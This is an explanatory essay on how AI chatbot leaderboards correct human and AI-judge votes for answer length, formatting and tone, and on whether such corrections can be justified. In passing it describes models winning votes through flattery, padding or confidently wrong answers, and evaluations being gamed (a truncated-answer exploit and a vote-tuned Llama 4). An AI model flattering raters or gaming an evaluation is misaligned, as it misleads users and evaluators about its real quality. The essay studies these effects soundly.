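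On a large site, comparisons between other models can help to estimate γ, but this assumes that raters value extra length from A as much as they value it from other models. If most models gain votes by adding detail and A only repeats itself, the γ estimated from the others may be wrong for A.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) discusses this problem for Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, which needs both long and short answers from every model, a requirement statisticians call positivity. One training method had made a model's answers 1,883 characters longer on average, so the paper warns that the model's corrected win rate may be inaccurate. It suggests asking such models to write some shorter or longer answers, so that the regression has suitable comparisons.

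Someone could also exploit the problem deliberately. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but its corrected rate without regularization was 25.9%, because nearly all the losses came with very short answers and the regression attributed them to length. A penalty on the length weight reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. The trick would not have helped a developer, since unaltered versions of GPT-4 had corrected win rates of 30% or more.

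A model in Huang and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to interpret ratings when answers differ greatly in length. In the first round, its median answer had 61 tokens, and it rated 207 points below NVIDIA's version even after style control. After further training, its median answer had 508 tokens and the corrected gap was 35 points. If style control removed the whole effect of length, the improvement came from better content. But raters may dislike a 61-token answer much more than the linear regression predicts, in which case some of the votes the first version lost for being so short were wrongly attributed to its content.

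### What an experiment adds

Li and colleagues described their analysis as observational and said they hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. In such a trial, researchers vary these features themselves rather than relying on the differences the models happened to produce.

A simple trial could separate the effect of padding from that of useful content in the example. For each of the 400 comparisons in which A's answer was longer, researchers would toss a coin to decide whether to pad B's answer with repetition until it was as long as A's or leave it unchanged. New raters would then vote on all 400 pairs.

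| Version of B's answer | A's win rate if raters reward padding | A's win rate if raters reward its content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 75% |
| Padded to A's length | 50% | About 75% |

Because a coin flip determines which answers get the padding, the padded and unpadded groups should have similar questions and equally good answers. Any difference in A's win rate between the groups, beyond chance, would then come from the padding. The second column assumes that raters ignore the repetition. If it annoyed them, A's win rate would rise above 75%.

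A real trial needs many altered answers, and researchers usually have a language model write them. But a model asked to change one feature often changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while rewriting a text, even when asked to change only the tone. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then measure the effect of fewer typos as well as the effect of the new tone.

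Their solution is to rewrite each text twice. To study the effect of a positive tone, they have the model make a positive text negative, then make the negative version positive again. They compare the two rewritten versions and ignore the original. The model has corrected the spelling in both, so the effects of the corrections cancel out.

This works under two conditions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewriting. For example, the model must not fix more typos when it makes a text positive than when it makes one negative. Second, the effect of those changes must be the same for positive and negative texts. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward model scores rather than on human votes.

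In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double rewriting with human raters. They altered answers by adding length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the result for each pair.

Averaged across the five features, people slightly preferred the versions without the feature (correlation −0.12). The flattering versions won about half the time. People seemed to like lists, because the reward models usually chose the version with a list and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Lists had almost no effect in compar:IA's full regression, perhaps because the questions and raters differed, or because the regression attributed some of the effect of lists to other features.

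The rewritten answers show how hard it is to change length alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe lengthening as adding redundant phrases, but in their example, the longer version of a short statement about the benefits of exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. These additions are information, so a preference for the longer version would not show that raters like padding. The list example comes much closer to changing only the format, because it presents almost the same benefits as numbered points.

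Han assigned the length before the model wrote anything. For the investment questions, Han asked three versions of the model for answers of about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Software then searched the answers for the required warnings. Han grouped the results by the length requested rather than the length produced, because whatever makes an answer miss the requested length may also affect whether it includes a warning.

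At 100 and 200 characters, the model trained to write briefly gave warnings about as often as the original model. At 400 and 800 characters, it gave them 3 to 5 percentage points less often, compared with about 22 points less often when both models chose their own length. Shorter answers were enough to produce most of the original drop, although Han does not conclude that they actually caused it. Han also could not confirm afterwards that each set of recorded investment answers came from the intended model. A voting site could assign lengths in the same way and ask people to compare the answers.

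Even then, the site would not learn the effect of length alone, since each model would still choose what to leave out. Reber and colleagues similarly point out that different rewriting instructions change different things, so researchers have to specify exactly what they mean by a feature. The size of the effect can also depend on whether answers are lengthened or shortened. Adding 300 words to B's answers may help B less than cutting 300 words from A's hurts A, and averaging the two would not give the effect of either change.

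An experiment can't determine what the score should measure either. Suppose a site shows people identical text with and without bold type, and the bold version wins 55% of the time. The experiment shows that bold type caused the extra 5 percentage points, but whether they belong in the score still depends on what the score is meant to measure.

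## How evaluators justify correcting or not correcting

An evaluator who has computed both a raw and a corrected ranking still has to decide which one visitors see first. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded the positions on compar:IA's public leaderboard on 27 July 2026. GPT-5.3 ranked first among 112 models with style control on and 47th with it off, while Mistral Medium ranked 28th with it on and 2nd with it off. They note that the site has style control on by default, so a visitor who changed no settings saw GPT-5.3 in first place.

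Evaluators have given several reasons for correcting or not correcting preference data. Some support correcting an AI judge but not human voters, and others would apply equally well to the uncorrected ranking.

### Isolating capability

When Li and colleagues introduced style control on Arena, they imagined two models. One writes good code and accurate answers, but tersely. The other is less accurate and writes long, attractive, "flowery" answers. They argued that a single score can't show which is better, and that people should be able to see the effects of style and substance separately. They expected the corrected score to be closer to a model's "intrinsic ability". Scale AI gave a similar reason for correcting Showdown, saying that its rankings should reflect "underlying capabilities rather than superficial aspects of presentation".

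Neither regression includes a measure of ability. Both estimate how far the votes follow a few listed features and attribute the rest to the models. That remainder includes accuracy, but also flattery, unfounded confidence and anything else that wins votes. Suppose two answers have the same length and formatting, but one confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine. If the rater misses the error and chooses that answer, style control does not adjust the vote, and the model's supposed ability score goes up. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that a corrected strength "should not be read as pure skill".

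An evaluator cannot tell from the votes when a correction has removed all the effects of style and left only ability. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduced a later correction to Arena's rankings, for emoji and emotional tone, and some models moved again.

Scale AI also describes its target in two ways. Its report introduces Showdown as a leaderboard "designed to reflect human preferences", but Scale AI then removes the effects of length and formatting, which a ranking of what users prefer would keep. The corrections changed which company came first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led without them, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat led with all three and Gemini fell to fourth. Scale AI did not compare either ranking with a separate test of ability.

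Showdown has a better case for correcting formatting when the test itself causes the difference, as it did when OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth. An evaluator can defend that adjustment without claiming that formatting is superficial, because it compensates for test conditions that o3's users may not encounter elsewhere. But when Showdown also corrected for length and loading time, o3 was ninth again.

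Evaluators also appeal to what they already believe about the models. Li and colleagues began their post by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". After the correction, Claude models rose and GPT-4o mini fell. On compar:IA, the corrected ranking also looks more plausible to anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to lead. Zilinskas and colleagues call this plausibility face validity and say it cannot replace independent validation, because the expectation comes from earlier beliefs and other rankings.

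The same correction also produced less plausible results. It moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 12th on compar:IA and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, widening Flash's lead from ten places to fifteen. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scores much higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability (154.9 against 140.3). An evaluator who notices only the rank changes that match expectations could make almost any correction look successful.

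### Agreement with an outside measure

Dubois and colleagues justified correcting AlpacaEval's AI judge for length by comparing its ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correction raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, so chance remains a possible explanation. Two simpler corrections reached 0.95 and 0.96.

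Dubois and colleagues compared their results with Arena's ranking from early 2024. Arena did not add style control until months later, so the ranking was based on human votes that had not been corrected for length or formatting. They called it a "silver standard" and acknowledged that internet users may respond to surface features. Their result shows that removing an AI judge's own preference for length makes it rank models more as people do.

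AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because, in the data they had analyzed, people showed biases similar to the AI judge's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge in ways that probably would not have worked on people. Correcting for length lowered the rankings of several openly available models with very long answers and raised those of many commercial models that wrote less. One version of GPT-4 rose 20 places.

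Testing for agreement with Arena's ranking can't justify correcting the human votes behind it. The uncorrected ranking agrees perfectly with itself, so any correction would either leave the agreement unchanged or reduce it. The test also doesn't show that an AI judge should ignore length completely. If people mildly prefer longer answers, the judge that best imitates them would too. Dubois and colleagues showed that removing the judge's length preference brought it closer to people than leaving it at full strength, but a partial correction might have brought it closer still.

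To test whether corrected human votes reflect ability better than uncorrected ones, evaluators need a measure of ability that isn't based on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of compar:IA's ranking with seven benchmarks, standard tests that mostly have checkable answers. The benchmarks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) and programming (SciCode and Aider Polyglot). The table gives the Spearman correlation of each ranking with each benchmark.

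| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
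| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks. The larger correction lowered it with six, and the exception, Aider Polyglot, had only ten models. But none of these differences is statistically clear. For the Epoch index, the effect of correcting for formatting could plausibly be anything from a drop of 0.079 to a rise of 0.054. The seven drops are also weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the comparisons use the same votes and many of the same models.

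The drops fit the possibility, raised earlier, that better models organize their answers more clearly, but the figures are too uncertain to establish it.

The benchmarks may also be a poor measure of how well models answer much of what people ask on compar:IA. A correction could make the ranking a better guide to which model explains French inheritance law well without bringing it closer to a ranking by advanced mathematics. The comparison also left out the models that moved most on the live site, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, because they were not among the 38 matched with the Epoch index. The site's default correction covers length and formatting, which is more than the first correction in the table covers and less than the second.

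Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with four versions of Arena's. This time, correcting for formatting raised the correlation in all four cases, by 0.008 to 0.072, though chance could again explain every difference. The largest rise was with Arena's style-controlled ranking of French votes. Removing the effect of formatting from two rankings can by itself make them more alike, so this is weak evidence that either ranking measures ability better.

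### Resistance to gaming

Another reason for correcting scores is to stop developers from raising them without improving their models. Dubois and colleagues addressed this by asking models for concise or detailed answers. They ran this test on the version of GPT-4 described earlier and on five other models.

With no special instruction, Claude 2.1 had a raw win rate of 15.7%, behind Mixtral at 18.3% and almost level with an older GPT-4 at 15.8%. Asking Claude for detail raised its rate to 24.4%, well ahead of both. After correction, the same instruction raised Claude's rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, which only brought it level with the older GPT-4, at 30.2%. Mixtral's corrected win rate stayed between 23.0% and 23.7% whatever the instruction. Across the models, the spread in scores between the three versions of the prompt, relative to the scores themselves, fell from 25% to 10%.

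An AI judge that rewards length gives developers a reason to add text whether or not it helps anyone. This is a good reason to correct the judge, even if long answers really are better on average. Dubois and colleagues point out that a feature can predict people's preferences well at first and then stop doing so once developers optimize for it. But correcting for length also removes the reward for adding text that does help.

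The case for correction is weaker for human votes, because people seem harder to exploit through length. Asking GPT-4 for detail raised its win rate with the AI judge by 14 percentage points, whereas on compar:IA one standard deviation of extra length raises an even chance of winning to only about 52%. The two figures measure different changes in length, but they give little reason to think that asking for more detail would sway people as much.

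Developers do tune models for human voters, though. In April 2025, the version of Meta's new Llama 4 on Arena differed from the one Meta had released to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its match-ups, added the public version to the site and changed its rules for developers. None of these steps required a statistical correction. Arena made style control the default the following month, but the timing alone does not show that Llama 4 was the reason.

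Style control for length and formatting would block only some of the ways to tune a model for votes, because developers can still gain from tone, praise or emoji. LMArena studied tone because it observed that recent models wrote more emotionally than earlier ones. That change may be unrelated to the leaderboard, but it shows how a site can end up adding one feature after another to its correction. A correction can also create new ways to game an evaluation, as Dubois and colleagues showed with their truncated answers.

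Evaluators can make gaming harder without changing the scores. Scale AI refuses to give outsiders the votes behind its rankings and waits at least 60 days before sharing similar data. Prolific keeps HUMAINE's conversations private, partly to stop developers from fitting their models to them. Compar:IA can't use this defense because publishing its data is one of its main purposes.

### Stable rankings and large moves

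Some evaluators point out that correction hardly changes their rankings. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between MedArena's scores with and without style control, and concluded that the rankings were stable. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first.

Prolific reports an even higher correlation, 0.99, for its alternative HUMAINE ranking, the taste board. Prolific defines taste as the ability to recognize that an answer is good, as opposed to just liking it. To produce this ranking, it removes the estimated effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence from the models' scores. The top four models stayed in the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth.

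Prolific describes the board as experimental and advises readers to treat the moves as a rough indication, because an AI judge scored the features. The board's name also overstates what the method can do, because the board uses the same raters' choices as the ordinary ranking, and errors unrelated to flattery, length or confidence affect both equally.

A correlation between old and new scores can stay high while individual models move many places in the ranking, partly because it depends mostly on the large differences between strong and weak models. Suppose the scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 100 points, and a correction moves each model up or down by an amount unrelated to its score, typically about 17 points. The correlation would still be about 0.985. But in the Arena ranking described earlier, the first 30 places spanned only 45 points, so a change of 17 points could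 move a model about eleven places.

The second reason is that a correlation averages over all the models. For rankings without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the number of places each one moves. Suppose that, among 116 models, one falls from 3rd to 24th and the 21 models it passes each rise by one place. The sum of the squared moves is 21² + 21 = 462, and the correlation is 0.998. The company whose model fell 21 places would hardly call the ranking stable.

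When Zilinskas and colleagues corrected compar:IA scores for formatting alone, the new scores had a correlation of 0.985 with the old ones. But three models from the French company Mistral left the top ten, falling from 2nd to 15th, 3rd to 24th and 9th to 33rd. A larger adjustment moved 36 models by ten places or more, yet the correlation with the old scores was still 0.931.

How much correcting for formatting matters depends on what people use the ranking for. Only 5.3% of compar:IA's votes were between two models whose order changed after the correction, so someone who wants to know which of two models is stronger will usually get the same answer from either ranking. But the shortlist may change for people who consider only the top five models.

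Scores can also change a lot without affecting the ranks. Among the ten models in MedArena's comparison table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points from the correction but stayed ninth, because the eighth-place model was still 32 points ahead. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points. Both changes are about as large as the scores' margins of error, so MedArena has too few votes to show precisely how much style affects its ranking.

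Even an unchanged ranking would not show whether correcting the data was right, because both versions could still reward the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may prefer answers that are persuasive but wrong. A ranking also shows only how models compare with one another. Prolific notes that if every model became more flattering at the same time, the ranking would not show it.

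### Publishing both rankings

When Termignon and colleagues described compar:IA's data in early 2026, they expected voters to favor answers that are longer, more confident or full of emoji, even when the information is no better. They considered this hard to separate from genuine preference, and said many such effects reflect how people judge rather than mistakes in recording their judgments. In their view, these biases "do not invalidate the collected data". They published the votes so that other researchers could study the biases and correct for them as they saw fit.

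This is a sound reason for keeping the original votes, because a researcher can use them to compute a corrected ranking but can't recover them from one. But it doesn't settle what a leaderboard should show. Termignon and colleagues themselves add that some voters may not read both answers and may judge by length or tone, so their votes may not match their considered preferences.

By July 2026, compar:IA was showing a corrected ranking by default. Zilinskas, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues now recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side. The difference between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on the measured features, but not which position is right. They also advise choosing the corrections in advance, so that an evaluator can't try several sets of features and keep the one that produces the expected winner.

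Publishing both a raw and a corrected ranking lets readers choose the one that suits their purpose. A company whose application displays bold text and headings may want the raw ranking, while one whose application strips them out may prefer the ranking corrected for formatting. But many visitors will look only at the ranking shown first, so the site still has to choose a default. On compar:IA, that choice determined whether most people saw GPT-5.3 in 1st place or 47th.

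Arena also publishes both rankings, and has shown the style-controlled one by default since May 2025. Publishing both achieves one of Li and colleagues' aims for style control, which was to let people see the effect of style separately. Their other aim was to bring scores closer to a model's ability. Showing that style control does this would need evidence from outside the votes, and their post reported only how the correction changed the ranking.

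| Evaluator | What the score is meant to show | Features corrected | Reason given | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (Li and colleagues) | A model's "intrinsic ability" | Length, headings, bold text, lists | To separate substance from style | Changes in rank and the weight of each feature |
| Showdown (Scale AI) | Both "human preferences" and "underlying capabilities" | Length, formatting, loading time | Presentation can sway users | Win rates by length and changes in rank |
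| AlpacaEval (Dubois and colleagues) | What an AI judge would prefer at equal length | Length | Developers can exploit the judge's liking for length | Closer agreement with human votes, and less effect from asking for longer or shorter answers |
| MedArena (Wu and colleagues) | Clinicians' preferences | Length, headings, bold text, lists, citations | To check whether style drives the ranking | Correlation of 0.96 with the raw scores |
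| HUMAINE taste board (Prolific) | Quality, as opposed to popularity | Flattery, length, unfounded confidence | Some answers win by pleasing people | Correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary ranking, and each model's change in rank |
| compar:IA's published votes (Termignon and colleagues) | Users' relative preferences | None | Style is hard to separate from genuine preference, and others can correct later | Earlier research on rater biases |
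| compar:IA study (Zilinskas and colleagues) | How far a rank depends on presentation | Formatting alone, then with length and language | Neither ranking is a definitive measure of quality | Comparisons with seven benchmarks and with Arena |

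## The argument for taking votes as they are

Termignon and colleagues published uncorrected votes partly because they found it hard to separate the effects of style from genuine preference. A bolder position is that nobody can separate them using votes alone, so evaluators should stop trying. The argument has five steps:

1. A model's score should reflect what users want.
2. Users' votes are the best evidence of what they want.
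3. Choices alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.
4. Anyone who corrects the votes therefore adds their own values.
5. So the votes should stand.

The researchers who ran Arena have defended parts of this argument. The claim about wants and mistakes comes from a mathematical result about inferring goals from behavior. Some economists have made a similar case about consumers.

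### What a vote shows

The argument starts from what users want, so it has no force for someone who wants to rank models by accuracy.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who led Arena, explained why they relied on votes in a Latent Space podcast interview, *In the Arena*, recorded while style control was still optional. Chiang pointed out that an email or a story has no correct version to grade it against. Chiang's team first wanted to show how its own chatbot compared with others. The team hid the models' names and let visitors vote so that "the community decides which one is better, not us".

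Angelopoulos made modest claims about Arena's voters. He said that they tend to be enthusiasts or people who like games, and that Arena represents only "the people that come and vote". He also said that other things besides votes are worth measuring on less subjective tasks, and that users differ in skill, which is hard to measure on Arena.

One objection is that voting for an answer doesn't commit the voter to using it. When economists infer what people want from what they buy, the buyers have paid for the goods and have to keep them. A visitor to Arena pays nothing and can vote before trying the advice, so someone comparing two cake recipes will probably vote without baking either.

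What people choose for later can depend on when they choose it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which workers picked free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Similarly, a rater might enjoy reading a long, chatty recipe but regret its length while cooking.

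Votes can also miss qualities that users plainly want, such as correctness. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites several studies to support the view that preference votes favor answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that they are correct, honest or safe. For example, someone who asks about the dose of a medicine wants the correct dose, but their vote records only which answer looked correct to them.

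Whether votes are still the best evidence depends on the request. For an email, the user's vote is probably better evidence of what the user wanted than anything an outsider could supply, but for the medicine, a pharmacist's check would be better evidence than the user's vote.

### Goals and mistakes

Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two answers. She may want length and be good at spotting it, or she may want information and mistake length for it. Both explanations predict the same votes. A long-winded model deserves the points it gains from her votes if she wants length, but it may not if she wants information.

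Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is very general. They describe a person using two parts. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns those wants into behavior, and includes all the person's reasoning and biases. The resulting behavior, π (pi), is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

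p(R) = π.

An observer who sees only the behavior π has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R, which is like trying to find two numbers from their sum. Every reward function fits the behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. The rater's votes are therefore consistent with any goal, even a hatred of long answers. More votes would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

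Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three of the simplest explanations for any behavior are absurd or empty:

| What the rater wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit, and would follow it whatever she wanted |
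| To make exactly the choices she makes | She always succeeds |
| To avoid exactly the choices she makes | She always fails |

Each of these explanations needs only a few more lines of code than a description of the rater's behavior. Every explanation has to reproduce that behavior, so none can be much shorter than these.

A believable explanation needs more detail. If the rater mistakes length for information, the program has to specify how strongly and on which subjects. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include many such details, so a preference for simplicity leads to explanations that nobody believes.

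Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation of a person's choices from one in which the person wants the opposite and chooses against those wants. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same choices, and describing the reversals takes very little extra code.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that their results about the simple explanations hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that believable explanations are longer, and support this with examples such as the chocolate and wine.

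### Evidence beyond the choice

The result applies only to choices, and evaluators can often find out more. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She stays in the game, and they compare cards. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has that pair. Her choice is the same either way, but someone who could see whether she was calculating the odds or studying Bob's manner could tell which goal she had.

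Researchers could do something similar with the rater who always picks the longer answer. They could ask her which answer told her more, then count the relevant facts in each. If she named the longer answer and it contained fewer relevant facts, most people would conclude that she wanted information and made a mistake. They would assume that she described her reasons honestly and that her stated goal counts for more than her habit.

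Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they concern what someone's goals are likely to be and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone can't supply them. But people judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair" and hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, could settle the rest.

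The modest assumption that people who ask factual questions usually want true answers is enough to classify the Arena vote for the wrong cake pan as a mistake. It doesn't settle how much of a preference for length is a mistake, because some people want more detail than others. Choices alone therefore cannot separate what people want from their mistakes, but this is a much bigger problem for some corrections than for others.

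### The flawless inner agent

Economists have traditionally judged policies by how far they give people what they prefer, and assumed that the way options are presented does not change those preferences. Experiments have repeatedly contradicted this assumption. Infante and colleagues describe one in which students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

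Suppose raters prefer answer A when it has headings, but prefer answer B when both are plain text. If headings are irrelevant, these choices are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one was wrong. Style control treats the choice made when formatting is equal as the right one.

Many behavioral economists treat such inconsistencies as errors. They try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining psychologically how the inner agent reasons or why it would have a settled preference about everything.

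Their main example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and access to all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do. If these facts do not settle which is better for him, he will still feel Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for an economist to recover.

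A rater choosing between a formal answer and a chatty one that are equally correct may have no fixed preference between them. Even with perfect information, she might pick whichever suited her mood. If so, an evaluator who claimed to have recovered her true preference would have made it up.

Infante and colleagues criticize a method that works much like style control. In one example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to a survey about health risks. Analysts fit those answers with a model that includes terms for biases, such as giving losses extra weight. They then set these terms to the values an unbiased person would have and use the adjusted model to choose the treatment. Style control similarly estimates a weight for length and then sets the length difference to zero. Infante and colleagues object that a model can predict people's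 choices well without describing how they reasoned, so a good fit does not show that the part removed was an error.

These critics accept a more modest use of the same mathematics, which they call regularization. An economist mapping unemployment may need to give every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others have none. The economist can make a rough choice without claiming to have discovered where people really live. Similarly, an evaluator could publish an estimate of how models would rank if their answers were equally long, as long as nobody presented it as what users really want. So this critique limits what evaluators can claim for a corrected ranking, but it gives them no reason to keep only the raw one.

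Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are mistakes. When suppliers sell identical energy under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake because customers want to pay less, and which tariff is cheapest isn't a matter of opinion. The cake-pan vote is similar because the question about the pan's area has a right answer. A preference for a chatty tone is closer to Joe's choice between cake and fruit. A preference for length can resemble either, depending on whether the extra words repeat something or add detail that only some readers want.

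*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification does not need an inner agent. It can rely instead on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's preferences are consistent with one another. This avoids the odd psychology, but consistency alone would not show whether the students overvalued the mug at $7.12 or undervalued it at $3.12. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticized, also replied, and in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

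### Paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child does enjoy chocolate, so wanting it is not a mistake, and the parent is openly overruling the child. But calling an adult's choice a mistake makes overruling it look like help. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, for example, recommend steering people towards choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves".

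The same objection applies to an evaluator who lowers a cheerful model's score and says the new score shows what users really prefer. Users may already know that they like cheerfulness. Infante and colleagues add that people who know their choices depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices. Similarly, a rater who knows that headings sway her may want her vote to count in full.

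Angelopoulos reasoned this way when a Latent Space host asked why style control was not yet Arena's default. He said making it the default would mean "introducing your opinion", and asked why his team's opinion should be the one that counted. He suggested putting the question to a vote. The host replied, "No opinion is an opinion." According to the transcript, Chiang then said, "There's no neutral choice here."

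The charge of paternalism is weaker against a leaderboard than against a parent or a government, because people can still use any model they like after a ranking is corrected. A site that also publishes the raw ranking hides nothing from them. The correction could also reflect users' values rather than the evaluator's. Angelopoulos proposed asking users whether length should count, although the majority would then decide for everyone else.

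Some corrections, such as Scale AI's adjustment for loading time, rely on values that almost everyone shares. An adjustment for warmth would be much more contentious.

### What an uncorrected ranking assumes

Even if every correction adds someone's values, that alone doesn't justify leaving the votes uncorrected, because an evaluator who treats raw scores as a measure of what users want also makes an assumption about users' mistakes.

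Researchers who infer people's goals from their behavior use the Bradley-Terry formula to describe someone who is noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the option they value more but make random mistakes, most often when the two options are close in value. Interpreting the models' strengths as how much users want their answers means assuming that raters make no other kind of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann note that human errors are often systematic, and that such errors distort the inferred goals. If raters mistake padding for content, the formula counts the padding as something they want.

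Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. An evaluator who took votes for flattering answers as proof that people want flattery could make a similar mistake.

Defenders of raw votes also can't appeal to simplicity. The idea that raters want exactly what they pick is one of the simplest explanations of their behavior, but the idea that they want the exact opposite is about as simple.

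Before it collected any votes, Arena also decided what should influence voters. It hides the models' names, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents anyone from judging a model by its reputation. People often care about brands when they choose products, and some would presumably vote differently if they could see the names. Hiding the names removes that influence as deliberately as style control removes the influence of length, but through the design of the test instead of a regression.

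An evaluator who claims only that the scores summarize how people voted doesn't have to assume anything about mistakes. This is a good use of raw votes, but the argument started from what users want, and this claim covers only what they picked.

Raw rankings require fewer decisions from the evaluator, which leaves fewer chances to favor a particular model. This practical advantage doesn't show that raw rankings are closer to what users want than corrected ones.

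### Users who want different things

The argument also assumes that all users want the same thing. One user might like short answers for some tasks and detailed ones for others, while another likes the reverse. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) uses this example to show that when a site fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes, it treats the differences between people as noise around a shared ranking.

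Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure these differences. They took the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times in an early Arena dataset of 13,383 users, ranked the models separately for each, and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. With the Bradley-Terry model, the average correlation was only 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43, and about 70% of users were below 0.5.

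These figures probably exaggerate how much people disagree. The dataset covered 20 models, so a user with 25 votes who saw all of them would have seen each two or three times on average. Even someone who shared the public's tastes exactly would produce a scrambled ranking from so few votes. The gap between the two methods also suggests that chance affected the results, since both used the same votes. A model that wins its only comparison can get an extreme Bradley-Terry strength, while its Elo rating rises by only about 16 points. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but greater sensitivity to chance would produce the same gap. Their test of whether the average correlations differed from zero does not show how much chance alone would have lowered them.

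Some of the differences between users do seem to be real. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's model scores from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley-Terry than assuming that every user matched the average. But they tested the method on only 18 users and chose the design of their prediction model by how well it did on those same users, which tends to make results look better than they are.

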